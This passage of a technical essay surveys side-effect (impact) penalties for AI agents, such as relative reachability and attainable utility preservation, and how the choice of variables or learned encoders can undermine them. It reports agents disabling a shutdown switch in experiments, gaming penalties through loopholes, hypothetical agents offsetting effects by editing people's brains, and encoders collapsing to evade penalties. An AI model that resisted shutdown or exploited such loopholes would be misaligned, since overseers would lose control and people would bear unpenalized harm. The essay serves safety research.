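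*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the measured agreement may reflect spurious correlations rather than shared content. It connects this to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If both horses and cows on dark nights trigger some state in a brain or network, it is hard to explain why the state represents "horse" rather than "horse, or cow on a dark night". Comparing two networks doesn't settle this, because both could have the same disjunctive concept.

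The most recent work is less negative about overall convergence. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strictness, and that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, similarity still rose with size. They consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also found convergence beyond close neighbours, in the network of links that connects all the items. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the links the networks shared in such comparisons joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

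For an impact penalty, disagreement about distances matters most. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports that convergence is weaker under tests that require closer agreement on distances. Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simplified mathematical model, two learners with different training objectives can agree on the order of all distances, given enough data, and still disagree on their sizes. Their experiments confirmed the main predictions within that model, but several of those predictions failed for trained networks outside its assumptions.

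When a penalty adds up changes, two networks that rank individual changes in the same order can still rank the totals differently. Suppose one network assigns three kinds of change the sizes 1, 2 and 3, and another assigns them 1, 4 and 9. Two changes of the middle kind then outweigh one of the largest kind under the first network (4 to 3), but not under the second (8 to 9).

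## Measuring what can still be achieved: relative reachability and attainable utility

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation compare what an agent can still do, whereas the measures discussed so far compare descriptions of the world. Once the robot has smashed the vase, it can't make the vase whole again, whether we call the vase "broken" or say that it no longer matches the mirror.

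### Half of the possible states

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability. They define the reachability R(x; y) as the probability that an agent in state x eventually gets to state y if it does its best to get there. In another version, y counts for less the longer the agent takes to reach it. The penalty is the average loss of reachability:

d(s; b) = (1/N) × the sum over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

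Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline and N is the number of states. Only losses count, so a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Suppose a room contains a vase and a lamp, each either intact or broken, which makes four states. While both are intact, the robot can reach all four, because it can break either object or both. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks the lamp as well, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 3/4.

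Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline. They penalized every irreversible act equally, so an agent that had broken one vase received no further penalty for breaking more. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in a small simulation where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box to the side, or take a shorter route by pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck. The agent can't exactly restore the starting position in either case, so the older measure penalized both pushes equally and the agent took the shorter route. With relative reachability it took the longer one, because a box stuck in a corner makes more states unreachable.

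The relative reachability penalty still grows slowly as damage increases. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first one makes half of all states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2. Breaking the other 99 can add at most another 1/2, because the penalty never exceeds 1.

Renaming the states does not change the result, because the formula depends only on which states can be reached from which others. In the example of the shelf with the vase, mirror and lamp, counting changed variables gave opposite answers in two equivalent languages. In both languages, the straight path breaks all three objects and makes seven of the eight states unreachable, while the detour breaks only the vase and makes four unreachable. With a weight of 3, the straight path is worth 10 − 2.625 = 7.375 and the detour 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, so the robot takes the detour in either language.

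This is consistent with the proof that only the discrete metric favours no language, because that proof covers only distances based on the descriptions of the two states. Reachability also uses the fact that an intact vase can become a broken one but not the reverse, which remains true when the states are described in another language.

Only someone who knows the time can translate the vase variable that switches at noon back into "intact" or "broken". Suppose the robot's ontology contains that variable, G, but no clock. If the robot smashes the vase at eleven, G is 0 until noon and 1 afterwards. Both values of G are still reachable, so the penalty is zero. Including the time in the state description solves this, because "intact at one o'clock" is then a separate state that the robot can no longer reach.

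### A thousand ways for a vase to be broken

Splitting is a harder problem, because the formula gives every state the same weight. Suppose we record k yes-or-no facts about the shards, such as whether a certain piece lies on the left half of the carpet. "Vase broken" then divides into 2ᵏ arrangements. Suppose also that the robot can turn any arrangement into any other by pushing the pieces around. With the lamp included, there are 2 + 2 × 2ᵏ states, and breaking the vase rules out only the two in which it is intact. The penalty is

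2 / (2 + 2 × 2ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + 2ᵏ)

For k = 0 this is 1/2, as before. For k = 10 it is 1/1,025, or about 0.001. With k = 10 and a weight of 3, the straight path is worth 9.997 and the detour 9, so the robot breaks the vase.

A weight above 1,025 would protect the vase, but it would distort other choices. Breaking the lamp still rules out half of the states, so its penalty would be more than 500 points. The robot would treat the lamp as about 500 times as important as the vase, only because nobody had described the lamp's fragments.

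The largest penalty can even fall on the wrong action. If we leave out the lamp and let the robot throw the pieces away, the vase has 1,026 states: one intact, 1,024 arrangements of shards and one with the pieces gone. Smashing the vase rules out only one of these states, while throwing the pieces away rules out 1,024, so the robot receives almost no penalty for smashing the vase and nearly the maximum for cleaning up.

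Extra detail doesn't distort the measurement if it divides all the states evenly. If the room also contains a coin that the robot can turn over, there are twice as many states with the vase intact and twice as many with it broken, so breaking the vase still makes half of all the states unreachable.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest some changes that bear on this problem, though they suggest them for other reasons. Computing the reachability of every state is impractical in a large environment, so they propose using a set of representative states. If a designer lets one heap of shards represent all the heaps, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1/2 again. But if the designer picks 20 of the 2,050 states at random, the chance that any of them contains an intact vase is only about 2%. They also propose weighting states by how much people value them, and learning the weights from human feedback.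 Giving each heap a weight of 1/1,024 would restore the penalty of 1/2, but the weights would then express what people care about.

A variant of relative reachability for very large environments counts a state as partly reachable if the agent can reach a similar one. This requires a measure of distance between states, which a designer without trusted variables still has to find.

### States that lead to the same results

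Computer scientists have a standard way to identify states that differ only in irrelevant detail. As *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains, two states are bisimilar if they bring the same immediate reward and lead to states that are themselves bisimilar. A graded version measures how far two states x and y are from this:

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ · W(x, y)

Here r is the reward, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. W is the average distance between the states that follow x and the states that follow y when we match them up as closely as possible.

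Suppose the reward is 1 for every hour in which the vase can hold flowers, γ is 0.9 and nobody touches anything. A heap of shards brings no reward, now or later, so the distance between any two heaps is 0. The distance between a heap and an intact vase is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If we merge all states at distance 0, the 1,024 heaps become one state, and the relative reachability penalty for breaking the vase is 1/2 again.

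If the reward is for moving the box, however, states with an intact vase and a broken one are also bisimilar, as long as neither gets in the way. Merging them reduces the penalty for breaking the vase to zero. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a theorem that the bisimulation distance between two states is at least as large as the difference in the best total reward an agent can get from them. That guarantee covers only the reward used to define the distance, so two states that are equally good for moving boxes can still be very different for someone who wants to put flowers in the vase.

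### Attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation measures impact directly in terms of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, ask the designer to supply a set of auxiliary rewards, which are goals that the agent is not pursuing. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total that the agent could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to pursue that goal. Later rewards again count for less. If ∅ stands for doing nothing, the penalty is

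Penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's objective is

r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where λ is the weight and Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅), the total the agent could attain after doing nothing.

Suppose one auxiliary reward gives 1 point per step while the vase can hold flowers, and another gives 1 point per step while the lamp can light the room. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. If the robot does nothing, it can attain 10 points for each goal. If it breaks the vase, it can attain 0 for flowers and 10 for light. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 20, so the ratio is 1/2. With λ at 3, the straight path is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 9.

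The formula penalizes gains as well as losses. If somebody is about to switch the robot off, disabling the switch would make the robot more able to pursue every auxiliary reward, since it can't pursue any of them while it is off. A penalty for losses alone would allow this. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, and so did an agent using relative reachability. The agent with the full penalty left the switch alone and passed the other four tests, which included not trapping a crate in a corner and not bumping into a person. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would pass all five if it used their baseline and also penalized gains.

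Relative reachability is nearly a special case of attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues write both in the form

d(s; b) = the sum over all x of wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

where each x is a source of value, Vₓ is how much of it the agent can attain and wₓ is its weight. For relative reachability, the sources of value are the states, all with equal weight, and f counts only losses. The shard example is therefore a case of badly chosen goals: 1,024 goals per lamp state for reaching particular heaps of shards, and one for having an intact vase.

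The penalty also depends on the zero point and scale of the auxiliary rewards. Adding 9 points per step to both rewards doesn't change how an agent pursuing either one would behave. But the robot can now attain 100 points for each goal after doing nothing, while breaking the vase still removes 10. The ratio falls from 1/2 to 10/200 = 0.05, the straight path is worth 9.85, and the robot breaks the vase. Turner and colleagues also offer a scale that avoids this problem by dividing by the penalty for some mild action. The relative size of the rewards still matters, since dividing the flower reward by 100 makes the vase count for much less than the lamp.

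### Goals chosen at random

Turner and colleagues did not have to choose goals carefully in their experiments. Each goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and as few as five of these goals were enough to prevent side effects. They argue that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Otherwise, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single random goal was enough in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

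These results are good evidence that the goals need not match what people want, but weaker evidence that the ontology doesn't matter. The random rewards were assigned to states that people had already described using sensible variables, such as the positions of the agent and the crate.

The vase and the lamp show how much the description can matter. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot can move quickly to the best state within reach and stay there. The expected maximum of n rewards is n/(n + 1). With four states in reach, the robot can expect 4/5 per step. Breaking the vase leaves two states in reach and lowers this to 2/3. The loss is 2/15, or a sixth of what the robot could have attained.

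If we now split the broken vase into 1,024 arrangements, the robot can expect 2,050/2,051 before breaking the vase and 2,048/2,049 afterwards, a loss of about 0.0000005. The loss from breaking the lamp is about a thousand times as large. A measure based on random goals is even more sensitive to such splitting than relative reachability, because a robot with 2,048 states left can almost always find one that is nearly as good as the best it has lost.

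Merging also removes the penalty for the breakage itself. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on "intact, or broken by the agent", they treat an intact vase and one the robot has smashed alike. The robot may still receive a penalty for another reason. For example, once the robot has smashed the vase, the cat can no longer break it, so a reward for the value 0 (broken by something other than the agent) becomes unattainable.

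Another way to avoid choosing goals would be to include all of them. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* had already proposed a penalty based on a large set U of utility functions, which assign a value to each way the world could turn out:

R = max over all u in U and all S of |E(u | S, AI on) − E(u | S, AI off)|

E is the expected value, and S is any selection from a list of other facts about the world. If the AI has little impact, learning that it is on should make little difference to how well any of these goals is expected to turn out. This measure compares the expected outcome for each goal, whereas attainable utility compares how well an agent could pursue it.

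If we ignore the other facts and let U contain every function that gives each cell of Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier measure a value between 0 and 1, the function with the largest difference gives 1 to every cell that the AI makes more likely and 0 to the rest. Its expected value changes by half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so R equals the summed penalty from Armstrong's 2012 version. That penalty is as large for an action that is certain to scratch a table as for burning the house down, so including every goal gives no reason to treat one change as more important than another.

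Armstrong and Levinstein propose a narrower set. They suggest having an AI select a class of utility functions that probably includes the ones people have or might have, and then adding various others in case of loopholes. If a scratch changes no function in the set by more than 0.01, its penalty is at most 0.01, while the fire's penalty can still be close to 1. The penalties differ because the set was chosen using information about what people care about.

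### Turner's argument against comparing world states

Turner came to think that comparing states of the world was the wrong approach. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), posted on the forum LessWrong under the name TurnTrout, Turner argued that impact happens to agents, and that an event has an impact on us if it changes how well we can get what we want. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would hugely change the state of the universe, but it wouldn't matter to us.

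In the first of Turner's two thought experiments about ontologies, you imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus while pretending not to know what anything is made of, and then imagine it again with your usual knowledge. Turner predicts that the bonus would feel equally important both times. If we judged impact by comparing states of the world in whatever ontology we had at the time, learning about molecules should have changed those judgments.

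The second is about an ontological crisis, in which someone learns that the world consists of particles and starts to doubt that love can exist. Turner went through such a crisis and remembers being unsure what was a big deal until the crisis was over. If our sense of impact compared world states in a fixed ontology, the crisis should not have affected it. The uncertainty makes sense if impact is a change in what we can achieve, because someone who doubts that anything is valuable doesn't know whether there is anything to achieve.

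The evidence is one person's memory and a prediction about how readers will feel, but the explanation of people's sense of impact is plausible. Its implications for a robot are less clear. A person who gets a bonus already has goals, and those goals determine which facts about the money matter. The robot in an attainable utility calculation has only the auxiliary rewards that somebody wrote down or drew at random, and these have to be defined in terms of some ontology.

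Turner concedes that the ontology "can't be ridiculous", for example by treating everything as a single state, but he accepts any ontology that lets us represent what we care about. A description with 1,024 heaps of shards passes this test, because we can still say whether the vase is intact. A description whose only variable for the vase is "intact, or broken by the agent" fails, because it gives an intact vase and one the agent broke the same value. The test is useful, but we can apply it only if we know that someone cares whether the vase is intact.

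The table compares the penalties for breaking the vase, assuming that only the robot can break things. It shows attainable utilities divided by the scale.

| Measure | Four ordinary states | Broken vase split into 1,024 arrangements | "Intact" merged with "broken by the agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | 1/2 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Attainable utility, many random goals | 1/6 | 0.0000005 | 0 |
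| Attainable utility, flowers and light | 1/2 | 1/2 | The flower goal can't be stated |

If the goals are fixed in advance, splitting does no harm, because none of the 1,024 heaps can hold flowers. Merging does cause a problem, but an obvious one, since a designer who tries to write down the flower goal will find that they can't express it in the ontology.

### Choosing goals instead of variables

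Filan, who proposed the data centre case, objected in a forum discussion with Turner that a distribution of reward functions in effect defines a representation of the world, and that if this representation differs too much from the one people care about, the penalty will either prevent the agent from doing anything realistic or fail to prevent harm. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is consistent with this description, since it treats the penalty as an estimate of a distance that depends on a chosen distribution of rewards.

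Turner had asked what would happen in such cases if the only auxiliary reward were for staying switched on. In the data centre example, normal cooling earns 9 points and starting an ice age earns 10. If neither plan affects whether the agent stays on, both have the same penalty, so the agent starts the ice age. A second auxiliary reward, for growing wheat, would greatly increase the penalty for the ice age, but somebody has to think of including wheat or something else that depends on the climate.

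Turner expects simple or random rewards to work for advanced agents because power helps with almost any goal. An agent that took over factories and power stations to change the climate would also become harder to switch off, and the formula penalizes that gain in power. This is a good reason to expect the penalty to discourage takeovers, even if the designer chooses the goals badly. It gives little reason to expect the penalty to prevent damage when the agent already controls the machines it needs, or when the damage, such as a broken vase, doesn't affect its power.

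So with attainable utility, the choice of variables becomes a choice of goals. Attainable utility also suggests a better criterion for that choice, based on people's interests. A description may treat two states as the same only if the difference between them doesn't affect what people can achieve. This criterion gives the expected variables for the fan and the clock. It also includes the words of the burned letter, which natural latents left out, if someone wanted to read them.

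The criterion requires less information than a full account of human values. Suppose the designer knows that the condition of the vase matters but not whether people want it intact or broken, and adds one auxiliary reward for each. If the robot breaks the vase now, it loses the 10 points it could have attained for an intact vase. It can attain 10 points for a broken vase, compared with 9 if it waits a step before breaking it. The penalty is 10 + 1 = 11 and the scale is 10 + 9 = 19, so the ratio is about 0.58. With λ at 3, this is enough to make the robot take the detour. The penalty protects the vase because breaking it is irreversible, so nobody has to decide that vases should stay whole.

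Turner and colleagues imagine a practical version of this, training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment. These skills would later serve as auxiliary goals during a more ambitious task, and the agent would be penalized for disturbing vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment. This is easier than listing every possible accident, because a single goal covers every event that affects it. But it protects only what matters to the chosen goals. If the designer overlooks the climate and none of the goals depend on it, the agent could still cause an ice age.

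Knowing which facts matter is not always enough. Lindner and colleagues argue that measures of this kind still need a notion of how good or bad an effect is. In their example, an AI running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction releases 5 kilograms of oxygen, another releases 1 kilogram of poison, and both earn 10 points. With a penalty of β per kilogram, the first is worth 10 − 5β and the second 10 − β, so the AI prefers the poison for any positive β, until β is large enough that it shuts the plant down. Lindner and colleagues accept that attainable utility can distinguish the two reactions if the designer chooses suitable value functions, but they consider how to specify those functions an open problem. They add that a penalty on all impact would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

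More recently, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs. This gives statistical guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. Someone still has to specify which outcomes are undesirable, and no value of λ can distinguish between two actions that get the same task reward and the same scores.

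The designer must also decide whose abilities to measure. Relative reachability and attainable utility use the agent's abilities as a stand-in for people's. If a robot locks the kitchen and keeps the key, it can still reach every state it could before, but the people in the house can't get in without its help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) notes that an assistant can reduce a bystander's influence in this way without any change in reachability. It proposes measuring the bystander's empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next.

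According to Turner and colleagues, empowerment depends too much on how we encode the actions. It also measures how much control someone has, not what they control. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Empowerment can stay the same, because there is still one object to move, but a hungry customer can no longer eat the sushi.

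## Learned variables: whether a trained agent could exploit a bad ontology

In most of the examples so far, a designer writes down the variables, but an agent that learns from camera images or text forms many of its own during training. A bad ontology could help such an agent get around an impact penalty in three ways, none of which requires the agent to set out to deceive its designer. The agent may search for plans that its variables don't register, even if those variables never change. Training may alter the variables so that the penalty falls. Or the agent's behavior may affect the data and labels from which it learns its variables.

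### Searching for a loophole

When the variables are fixed, an agent can exploit a flaw in them just by searching over plans. If the highest-scoring plan has a large impact, adding a penalty may only move the agent to a similar plan whose impact the definition fails to count. Arbital calls this problem the "nearest unblocked neighbor". The more a perfect penalty would have restricted the agent, the more the agent gains by finding a flaw in the definition.

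Suppose the robot with the box has a penalty weight of 3, and its only variable for the vase is "the floor is clean", checked at the end of the task. Sweeping up takes time worth half a point.

| Plan | Task score | Change in "the floor is clean" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Take the straight path and leave the shards | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Take the straight path and sweep up | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

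A robot that considers both its route and what to do after it arrives smashes the vase and sweeps up. A designer who tested a simpler robot that compares only routes would see it take the detour and conclude that the penalty works.

Arbital calls this kind of shift a context change, and lists several that could occur as an agent becomes more capable. The agent may gain new ways to offset its effects, such as editing people's brains so that they don't notice them. It may also replace its model of the world, as in the earlier cases where it learns that everything it does affects everything else, or that atoms consist of quarks. Arbital therefore argues for a distance measure that works whether the agent models the world as chess moves, blocks of space or quantum fields, partly so that designers can watch the penalty operate while the agent is still weak. Otherwise the penalty might first fail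 when the agent is already too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

A more capable agent can also imagine stranger possibilities. Arbital describes a proposed penalty of the form X/Y, where Y could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. If X is 1 and there is one chance in a billion that Y is 10⁻¹², that possibility alone adds 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000 to the expected penalty. An agent would behave normally until it considered such universes, and would then spend all its effort on making them even less likely.

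Trained agents have already satisfied a penalty in ways its designers did not want. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a video game for measuring side effects. The game runs on a grid where cells live or die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. The agent earns points by creating patterns in marked places or by removing red cells. Fragile green patterns do not affect its score, but the benchmark measures how much the agent disturbs them compared with what would have happened without it.

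Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In levels where nothing else moved, the penalty helped a little. At 1 per cell, agents that removed red cells caused 0.19 of the possible damage to green patterns, compared with 0.27 without a penalty. In levels with "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells at random, a penalty of 0.5 raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed new cells to bring the board closer to its starting state. In levels where the agent only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

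The variables in SafeLife were sensible, and the problem was the starting-state baseline. Still, agents with no special skill at finding loopholes learned through ordinary training to reduce the number of changed cells in a way that increased the disturbance.

### When training changes the variables

An encoder is a part of a neural network that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers. Suppose a designer uses an encoder φ to describe the room and defines impact as the squared distance between the encodings of the actual state s′ and the baseline b:

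d(s′, b) = ‖φ(s′) − φ(b)‖²

If training adjusts φ as well as the robot's behavior to increase r − β · d, it can easily remove the penalty by giving every state the same encoding. The distance d is then 0 for any behavior and any weight β. Machine-learning researchers call this collapse.

With a linear encoder, we can work out which variables disappear first. Let x be a list of features of the room, let φ(x) = Wx for some matrix W, and let δ be the difference in features between the actual state and the baseline. The average penalty is β times the average of ‖Wδ‖². Its gradient with respect to W is 2βWΣ, where Σ is the average of δδᵀ, a matrix that records how much the robot usually changes each feature and which features it changes together. A training step of size η that reduces the penalty replaces W with

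W(I − 2ηβΣ)

where I is the identity matrix. If the robot never changes two features in the same run, each step multiplies the encoder's weight on feature i by 1 − 2ηβ times the average of δᵢ². The weights shrink fastest for the features that the robot changes most, and stay the same for features it never changes.

For example, suppose the robot breaks the vase in half of its runs and the lamp in one run in a hundred, and 2ηβ is 0.1. Each step then reduces the weight on the vase by 5% and the weight on the lamp by 0.1%. After 100 steps, the vase has 0.6% of its original weight and the lamp has 90%. Since the penalty depends on the square of the weight, the penalty for breaking the vase is now about 0.004% of its original size, while the penalty for breaking the lamp is still 82%. The encoder has in effect merged "intact" and "broken" for the object that the robot breaks most often.

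The result depends on whether the robot's behavior or the weight on the vase changes faster. If β is 3 and the weight starts at 1, the robot initially loses 3 points for breaking the vase and 1 point for taking the detour. If it switches to the detour right away, it stops changing the vase, and the weight stops shrinking. If it hasn't switched after 11 steps, the penalty for breaking the vase has fallen below 1 point, and it no longer has a reason to switch.

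This pressure exists only if the penalty influences the encoder. That happens when the programmer includes the penalty in a loss that also trains the encoder, or tries many encoders and keeps the one with the highest total score. Many reinforcement-learning programs instead treat each reward as a plain number and use it to adjust only the agent's choices.

### Collapse in practice

Nobody seems to have tried this with an impact penalty, but collapse is well documented in self-supervised learning, where networks learn from unlabelled data. In one common method, a network learns to predict its own encoding of the next observation. *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) points out that a constant encoding makes this prediction perfect but is useless for planning, because a planner has to tell states apart.

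*SJEPA* (2026) describes a closer parallel to an impact penalty. It studies networks that learn to encode observations so that simple rules describe how the encodings change. The easiest way to get simple rules is to give every observation the same encoding, because the rule "nothing ever changes" then always holds. This failure, called collapse, is already a general risk in this kind of learning, and training for simplicity adds a direct incentive for it. An impact penalty would create much the same incentive, because it rewards keeping changes in the encoding small.

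Researchers have also seen collapse begin in experiments. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains an encoding whose two components initially carry separate information. When the experimenters removed either of two safeguards from the training method, the components began to merge.

### Three remedies and what they leave open

One of those safeguards is a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two encodings being compared as fixed, so training adjusts the encoder only through the other. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a variant that compares the encoder's output with that of a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

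*Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves that blocking a gradient prevents collapse in linear models that predict their own next encoding. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) finds that blocking the gradient makes solutions without collapse possible in a simple model of classification. But *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a constant encoder, which gives every input the same output, achieves the lowest possible loss with or without the block. The block changes only the path that training takes, so a small loss is not evidence that the encoder has kept any information.

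The other safeguard in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* is a predictor that learns faster than the encoder. The paper's proof that the encoding can't collapse requires the predictor to be optimal at every moment. An impact penalty compares two encodings without a predictor, so the proof does not apply to it.

The block can be unreliable for a penalty because its protection can depend on which state is coded as 0. Suppose the encoding is w·x, where x describes the vase, and the program blocks the gradient through the baseline, in which the vase is intact. If we code an intact vase as 0 and a broken one as 1, the loss for breaking the vase is (w − 0)². Training can still reduce this loss by shrinking w, so the encoding collapses. If we code an intact vase as 1 and a broken one as 0, the loss is (0 − w)², but this w comes from the blocked baseline, so the gradient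 is zero and w doesn't change.

The programmer could block the gradient on both sides so that the penalty never trains the encoder, but then something else has to train it. If the task reward does, training pushes the encoder to keep track of the box but not of the vase.

Another remedy is to add a prediction loss, which makes the encoder keep the information it needs to predict something. That something has to be outside the encoder, such as the original camera image. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that if two losses both compare encodings with each other, a constant encoder can bring both to zero, so it is optimal however we weight them. Adding such a loss to an impact penalty has the same flaw.

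Even then, the encoder can avoid the penalty by scaling down its features. Suppose it multiplies every feature by 0.001, and the part of the network that reconstructs the image multiplies the result by 1,000. The reconstruction is as good as before, but the squared distances are a million times smaller. This is a recoding, like describing two particles by one thousandth of the difference between their positions.

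*Latent Representation Prediction Networks* lists a sphering layer among its remedies. This layer rescales the encoding so that all components have the same variance and no two are correlated, which rules out shrinking. But an encoder with few components still can't represent everything. If it has only one, it can minimize the penalty by encoding something that varies a lot and that the robot never affects, such as the weather outside the window. A reconstruction loss discourages leaving out the vase only to the extent that the vase affects the image. If the vase fills 1% of the picture, an encoder can omit it and still reconstruct the other 99%.

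Another of the paper's remedies is a contrastive loss, which pushes the encodings of different observations apart. Somebody has to decide which pairs count as different. If a photograph of a room with a whole vase and a photograph of the same room with a broken vase count as alike, the encoder learns to give them nearly the same encoding.

The third remedy is to train the encoder first and then freeze it. The penalty can no longer change the variables, so they cannot collapse during later training. But any mistakes in the encoder become permanent, and the agent can search for them as it would in a list of variables written by a person.

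### An auxiliary reward from a learned encoder

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a frozen encoder when they tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. This method penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue auxiliary rewards. Earlier tests had assigned a random reward to every state, which was impractical in environments with billions of states.

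The agent acted at random for the first 100,000 steps, and the resulting images were used to train an encoder that summarized each image as a single number. This number became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, a second network learned to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action. Both networks were then fixed, and the agent trained on its real task for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight slowly rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

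The results varied between tasks. The table compares the side effects with those of an agent trained by the same method without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Create patterns near spawners | 39% |

Near the spawners, the agent with the penalty also earned 11% more reward than the agent without it. A penalty for each changed cell prevented side effects better in two of the still environments, but near the spawners it usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward.

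This is good evidence that a learned variable can be useful even though nobody chose it with side effects in mind. It is also surprising, because reducing each board to a single number merges a huge number of different boards. The researchers' main explanation is again that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task itself.

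The choice of encoding did matter, however. When they replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the pixels, the penalty cut side effects by 48% near the spawners but made little difference in the other tasks. In most settings, making the encoding more detailed, by raising the number of components from 1 to as many as 64, increased side effects. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also gave poor results. They think the more complicated rewards were harder to learn, so the estimates of what the agent could attain were worse. Side effects also tended to increase when the agent had to handle more levels.

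The experiment provides little evidence about gerrymandered variables. The encoder was trained on data from random exploration and then frozen, so the penalty couldn't distort it and the agent's later behavior couldn't affect its training data. The researchers also didn't test an encoder designed to represent boards with and without green patterns identically. A direct test would check whether the agent destroys more green cells with such an encoder than with an ordinary one.

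Turner's 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the experiment. Later work on language-model agents kept the form of the penalty but replaced the learned encoder with scores from other models.

### Reading variables off a trained network

A designer might look for the variable "the vase is intact" inside the agent's existing network and base the penalty on that, instead of training a separate encoder. The designer then needs a way to check that the network contains this variable.

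One popular method tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher looks for a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables, then runs the network on two inputs. The researcher copies the activity that supposedly holds one variable from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions measures how well the algorithm fits the network.

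Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because every network then fits every algorithm for its task perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a list, that each layer keeps all information about the input, that each layer can still produce every output, that the network has enough suitably ordered neurons to match the algorithm's steps, and that the network solves the task. The result is related to the problem with Miller's weather, because a reversible map is a recoding, and a researcher who can recode the activity in any way can find whatever variables they are looking for.

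The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues found maps that fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights. They also fitted it to two small trained models that fail the task.

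If a designer uses a very flexible map to find "the vase is intact" in a network, that variable may come from the map rather than the network. The same method might just as easily find "intact, or broken by the agent", or the vase variable that switches at noon.

One way to make the test stricter is to try the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, it did poorly. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. But the new cases have to include cases where the two variables differ. For example, only a vase that the agent has broken can distinguish a map to "intact" from a map to "intact, or broken by the agent".

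The other way is to allow only linear maps, which rotate the activity and then read off a component. In the experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which one would expect if they measured something real. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally. Also, a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

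Linear maps would exclude some of the bad variables and allow others. Suppose the network stores v, which is 1 if the vase is intact, and k, which is 1 if the agent has broken it, as two separate components. Let t be 0 before noon and 1 afterwards. The variable that switches at noon is

G = v + t − 2vt

which contains a product, so no linear map can read it from v and t. The same is true of "the mirror matches the vase". But a vase can't be both intact and broken by the agent, so the merged variable is simply

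D = v + k

and a linear map can read it as easily as v. The restriction therefore excludes recodings like G and lets through a variable that hides the damage completely.

### Influencing the data and the labels

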